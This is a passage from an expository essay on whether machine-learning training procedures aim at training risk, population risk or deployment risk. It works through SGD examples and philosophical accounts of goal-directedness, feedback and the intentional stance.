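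Those later steps can still reduce the population risk. In the earlier example, a shopper predicts the same sugar content for every mango, and the loss is half the squared error. If the market average is 10 grams, with a standard deviation of 3, and the record has ten mangoes, then one pass with a step size of 0.5 gives a prediction that depends mostly on the last few mangoes. Its expected excess risk is about 1.5. Full-batch training on the same record converges to the average of all ten, with an expected excess risk of 0.45. The extra steps reduce the risk without new data because they use information from the record that the single pass had mostly lost.

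Koren and colleagues prove a more general result for SGD that draws its examples at random, with replacement, from a fixed sample. In 10,000 draws from 10,000 examples, about 3,700 examples never come up and about 2,600 come up more than once. The average step follows the slope of the training risk, but in convex problems a suitable average of the weights still has an excess population risk of order 1/√n, the same rate as for one pass over fresh data.

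So the reply covers procedures that reuse their data, since their results can still follow P. But it doesn't show that every additional pass helps. To test that, we would have to compare the procedure with and without the pass, averaged over many samples. In the problems of Vansover-Hager and colleagues, a second pass raises the population risk, and in repeated training on text the held-out loss eventually rises, although the gradients come from the same training loss throughout. We therefore can't tell from the computed quantity when further training stops lowering the population risk.

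### Feedback from the goal

Engineers and philosophers faced a related problem in the 1940s, when weapons began to steer themselves. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a roulette wheel does not, and neither does a clock, because its orderly movement has no particular end state. The torpedo also uses *negative feedback*, correcting its course according to how far it still is from the target.

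They contrasted this with purposeful behaviour that receives no signals from the goal once it has begun. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog too fast for anything it sees during the strike to change the movement.

No one in this debate compared training risk with population risk, so applying their accounts to the two goes beyond what they claimed. Full-batch training has feedback about the training risk, because every step depends on the remaining errors on the recorded examples. With respect to population risk, it resembles the snake's strike, because the recorded examples determine its direction and no new data from the population correct it.

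One-pass SGD gets noisy feedback about population risk because each new example is freshly drawn from P. It differs most from training on a fixed record when the goal moves, which is where Rosenblueth and colleagues thought continuous feedback most useful. Suppose the shopper's estimate is 10 grams when the market average rises to 14. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate will be about 13.9 on average after five new mangoes. Further training on the old record would leave it near 10.

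*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) restates two objections that the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised to such definitions in the late 1950s. One is that much goal-directed behaviour never reaches its goal, and sometimes the goal isn't there. A cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole, for example, gets no signals from a mouse, and there is no success from which an observer could infer its goal.

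Population risk similarly concerns absent cases. The shopper will meet mangoes that haven't grown yet, and no signal from them can reach the training run. Even one-pass SGD receives signals only from other mangoes, which count as feedback about the future ones only if both come from the same P. Strictly requiring signals from the goal would therefore rule out population risk as the objective of any kind of training. But it would also rule out catching a mouse as the goal of Scheffler's cat, which is a good reason to reject the requirement.

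Scheffler's other objection is the "difficulty of multiple goals". The cat's crouching is as consistent with waiting for a bird as with waiting for a mouse. Similarly, a successful training run lowers the training risk, the population risk and often the deployment risk, so the falling losses are consistent with any of the three being its objective.

Wimsatt says in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* that critics such as Scheffler were mainly attacking the assumption that we must treat a system as a black box. That restriction doesn't apply to training, because anyone with the code can inspect each step. Inspection shows that the gradients come from recorded examples, so training has no direct access to the population risk. But we can't learn from inspection whether those examples are also evidence about future ones, because that depends on where they came from.

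An obvious fix is to ask what would have happened in other circumstances. If a mouse had appeared, for example, the cat would have chased it. For training, we need a case where lowering the training risk raises the population risk. Purely random labels are a poor test because every model then has the same population risk, so fitting them cannot raise it. A data set in which only some labels are wrong is a better test. In the experiments of Mallinar and colleagues, training continued to lower the training risk by fitting the wrong labels, even though this raised the networks' error rate on new cases, and so their population risk. This is strong evidence that the objective in those runs was to lower the training risk rather than the population risk.

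Yet the result is different in the example of the two markets. If the shopper had lived near market B, the record would usually have led to the verdict that suits B. The market test changes P and the record with it, whereas the noisy-label test keeps P the same and gives the steps a chance to ignore the errors. Tugby argues that it is hard to define goal-directedness by what would happen in other circumstances without running into counterexamples, circularity or triviality. Training adds another difficulty, because the answer depends on which circumstances we change.

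### Marbles, disturbed runs and altered worlds

We could define a process's objective as whatever quantity its steps drive down, but Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, describes a problem for all definitions of this kind. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any starting point and after any small push, so it passes the usual tests for having a goal, but hardly anyone would say it has one. The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such systems with extra conditions, and Bedau finds counterexamples to each. For instance, a steel pendulum hung above a magnet meets the condition that a system have two independent restoring forces, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back. Gradient descent with weight decay also has two such forces, one from the loss and one from the penalty, so this condition wouldn't separate it from the pendulum.

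Chaudhari and Soatto provide another example of how easily a process can count as lowering something. They describe SGD by the distribution of its weights over many runs. In their continuous model, the following quantity never rises, and it reaches its minimum in the long run:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[\Phi(\theta)] - T\,H(\rho)$$

Here ρ is the current distribution of the weights, Φ is the potential, T is the strength of the noise and H is the entropy, which is larger when the weights are more spread out. But they define Φ from the long-run distribution, so the quantity measures how far the weights still are from their long-run behaviour. A deck of cards under repeated shuffling gets closer to a uniformly random order in the same sense, and shuffling doesn't need an objective. Their result is more informative than this because they also relate Φ to the gradient and the noise.

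Treating the quantity a process lowers as its objective also gives the wrong answer when the process fails. For the loss θ²/2, gradient descent with a step size of 2.5 takes θ from 1 to −1.5 and then to 2.25, so the training risk rises at every step. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that likewise overshoots its target by more each time. In both cases, it is more sensible to conclude that the process is badly tuned than that its objective is to get further away.

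Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, accepts the marble. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. He counts a marble-like ball in a valley as a weak case. His opening example is a program that finds √2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the current estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct it. (A moderately negative value would send it to −√2 instead, where the function is equally low.)

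The same test gives different results for training risk and population risk. In the earlier linear model with one training example, gradient descent from zero reaches the true weights, (2, 1). If someone overwrites the weights with (0, 3) during the run, the training risk still returns to zero, but the model predicts 3.4 for the new input (0, 1) instead of the correct 1. The run is therefore an optimizing system for training risk but not for population risk. In a convex problem, one-pass SGD would bring the population risk back down after such a disturbance, as long as enough fresh examples remained.

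Flint's definition applies to a physical system, so what counts as the objective can depend on what we include in the system. In one of his examples, the system includes a team of builders, who replace walls that somebody removed overnight. If we include a developer who checks each model on held-out data and restarts the runs that did badly, the system can recover from disturbances to population risk that the training run alone would not correct.

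Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which he developed in papers and books from 1971 onwards, starts from prediction. We treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and if this strategy reliably predicts what the system does, Dennett holds that there is nothing more to its having them. Here is how two such attributions do on results from earlier sections:

| Situation | If the aim were low training risk | If the aim were low population risk | Result |
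|---|---|---|---|
| Some labels are wrong, and fitting them harms predictions | Fits them | Leaves them unfitted | Networks trained to interpolation fit them |
| Many models fit the true labels exactly | Any of them will do | Picks one that predicts well | Small Inception is right on 85.8% of new images |
| One pass over the problems of Koren and colleagues | Training risk ends up low | Training risk may stay high | Training risk stays high |

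Neither attribution is right in every row, so the stance supports different answers for different kinds of training. We also don't need it for an individual run, because we can already predict every step from the update rule. Treating training as a search for low population risk is useful mainly for predicting how well a procedure will do on data that nobody has collected yet.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way, and proposes testing for this by intervention. For training, we can treat returning a model as the action and the model's loss on new cases as its effect. Suppose we reverse the quality of every green mango at the market, so that "good" is now wrong where it used to be right. If we do this before the shopper collects the record, the procedure adapts and returns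 the opposite verdict, but if we do it afterwards, it returns the same verdict as before. The procedure therefore passes the test with respect to population risk only when the intervention can affect its data.

This test comes closest to the tracked quantity, and it has the same weakness. A procedure tracks a risk only across some range of possible worlds, and somebody has to choose the range. If it includes all the worlds that Wolpert averaged over, no procedure tracks population risk better than any other. The choice also determines which risk a procedure tracks. If the Groningen stall and the supermarket changed together in every world in the range, the results would follow both the population risk and the deployment risk. To separate the two risks, we need worlds where one shop changes and the other doesn't. The choice need not be arbitrary, because a shopper who knows that the two shops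 have different suppliers has a good reason to include such worlds.

### Four procedures compared

The table applies the four meanings to four kinds of training.

| Procedure | Computed | Lowered | Tracked | Makers' usual standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch training to interpolation | slope of the training risk | training risk | population risk, to an extent that depends on the data and the implicit bias | population risk |
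| One-pass SGD | slope of the loss on new examples | population risk, on average | population risk | population risk |
| Training stopped by a validation set | slope of the training risk, and the validation loss | training risk by the steps, validation loss by the choice of model | population risk | population risk |
| Training for a shifted deployment | slope of the training risk, often with weights | the same training risk | deployment risk, as far as the data or weights reflect Q | deployment risk |

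In full-batch training, the answer depends on whether we ask about the run or the procedure. Everything in the run concerns training risk. The case for population risk rests on other possible samples and on the purposes of the people involved, which could differ without any change in the run. Suppose an archivist trains a network to reproduce the labels of a fixed collection of 10,000 photographs, so that the labels need less storage space. No new photographs will arrive, and the archivist wants only a low training risk. Another developer could run the same program on the same files in order to label new photographs.

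One-pass SGD comes closest to agreement, because only the computed quantity differs. In the problems that Koren and colleagues constructed, the choice of step size shows which risk the trainer cares about, even though the update rule stays the same. For 10,000 examples and ignoring constants, a step size of about 0.01 gives the best guarantee for population risk but leaves the training risk about 1 above its minimum. A step size of 0.001 reduces this excess to about 0.1 but weakens the guarantee for population risk by a factor of about five.

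A validation set gives the procedure feedback about population risk that the gradient steps lack. If we keep the training record but take the validation mangoes from a different market, the run produces the same 100 saved models, but the procedure may keep a different one. The same-sample argument therefore has to hold both sets fixed. This feedback is limited, though, because choosing one of 100 models conveys at most about 6.6 bits of information from the validation set. The training examples determine everything else about the model. If none of the saved models predicts well, we can detect that from the validation loss, but choosing among them can't produce a better one.

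Training for a shifted deployment produces the widest disagreement, because the makers' standard is a risk that the data may not reflect at all. Importance weights can help, as with the two camera systems from the discussion of shift. Weighted ERM selected the second system when half the driving was at night. If only 5% of driving is at night and the developer updates the weights, it selects the first, which errs 2.9% of the time against the second's 4.2%. If Q changed instead because night scenes started to look different, the data and weights would stay the same, and so would the selected system. The procedure therefore tracks deployment risk only for the kind of change that the weights describe.

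Without weights or any data from Q, low deployment risk is an objective only in the sense that people want it, and it is doubtful that this makes it an objective of the training process. Bedau points out that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't make the marble goal-directed. Tugby reports that many theorists think a designer's intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to have a particular goal. A system could come about by accident and still steer towards a target, and a weapon could home in on victims its designer never meant to harm. Explaining a machine's goal by its designer's goal also leaves the designer's goal unexplained.

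These objections are strong against mere wishes, but makers also act on what they want. Höltgen and Williamson (2024) observe in *Which distribution were you sampled from?* that researchers choose training methods that work well by the evaluation criterion, and that the problem formulation affects training mostly through that choice. Researchers soon drop a step size or architecture that gives poor results on held-out data. Today's procedures therefore exist partly because they performed well on new cases in the past, much as hearts exist partly because beating helped earlier animals survive.

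Selection of this kind gives population risk a causal role that it doesn't have in any single run. But makers don't observe population risk either. They compare averages over finite test sets, so the same-sample argument also applies to selection. If every test score had come out the same in a world with a different P, they would have kept the same procedures. The same reply applies too, because in such a world the scores would usually have been different. The reply is weaker for deployment risk, since years of selection on test sets from P favour procedures that do well under Q only where performance under P and Q is correlated.
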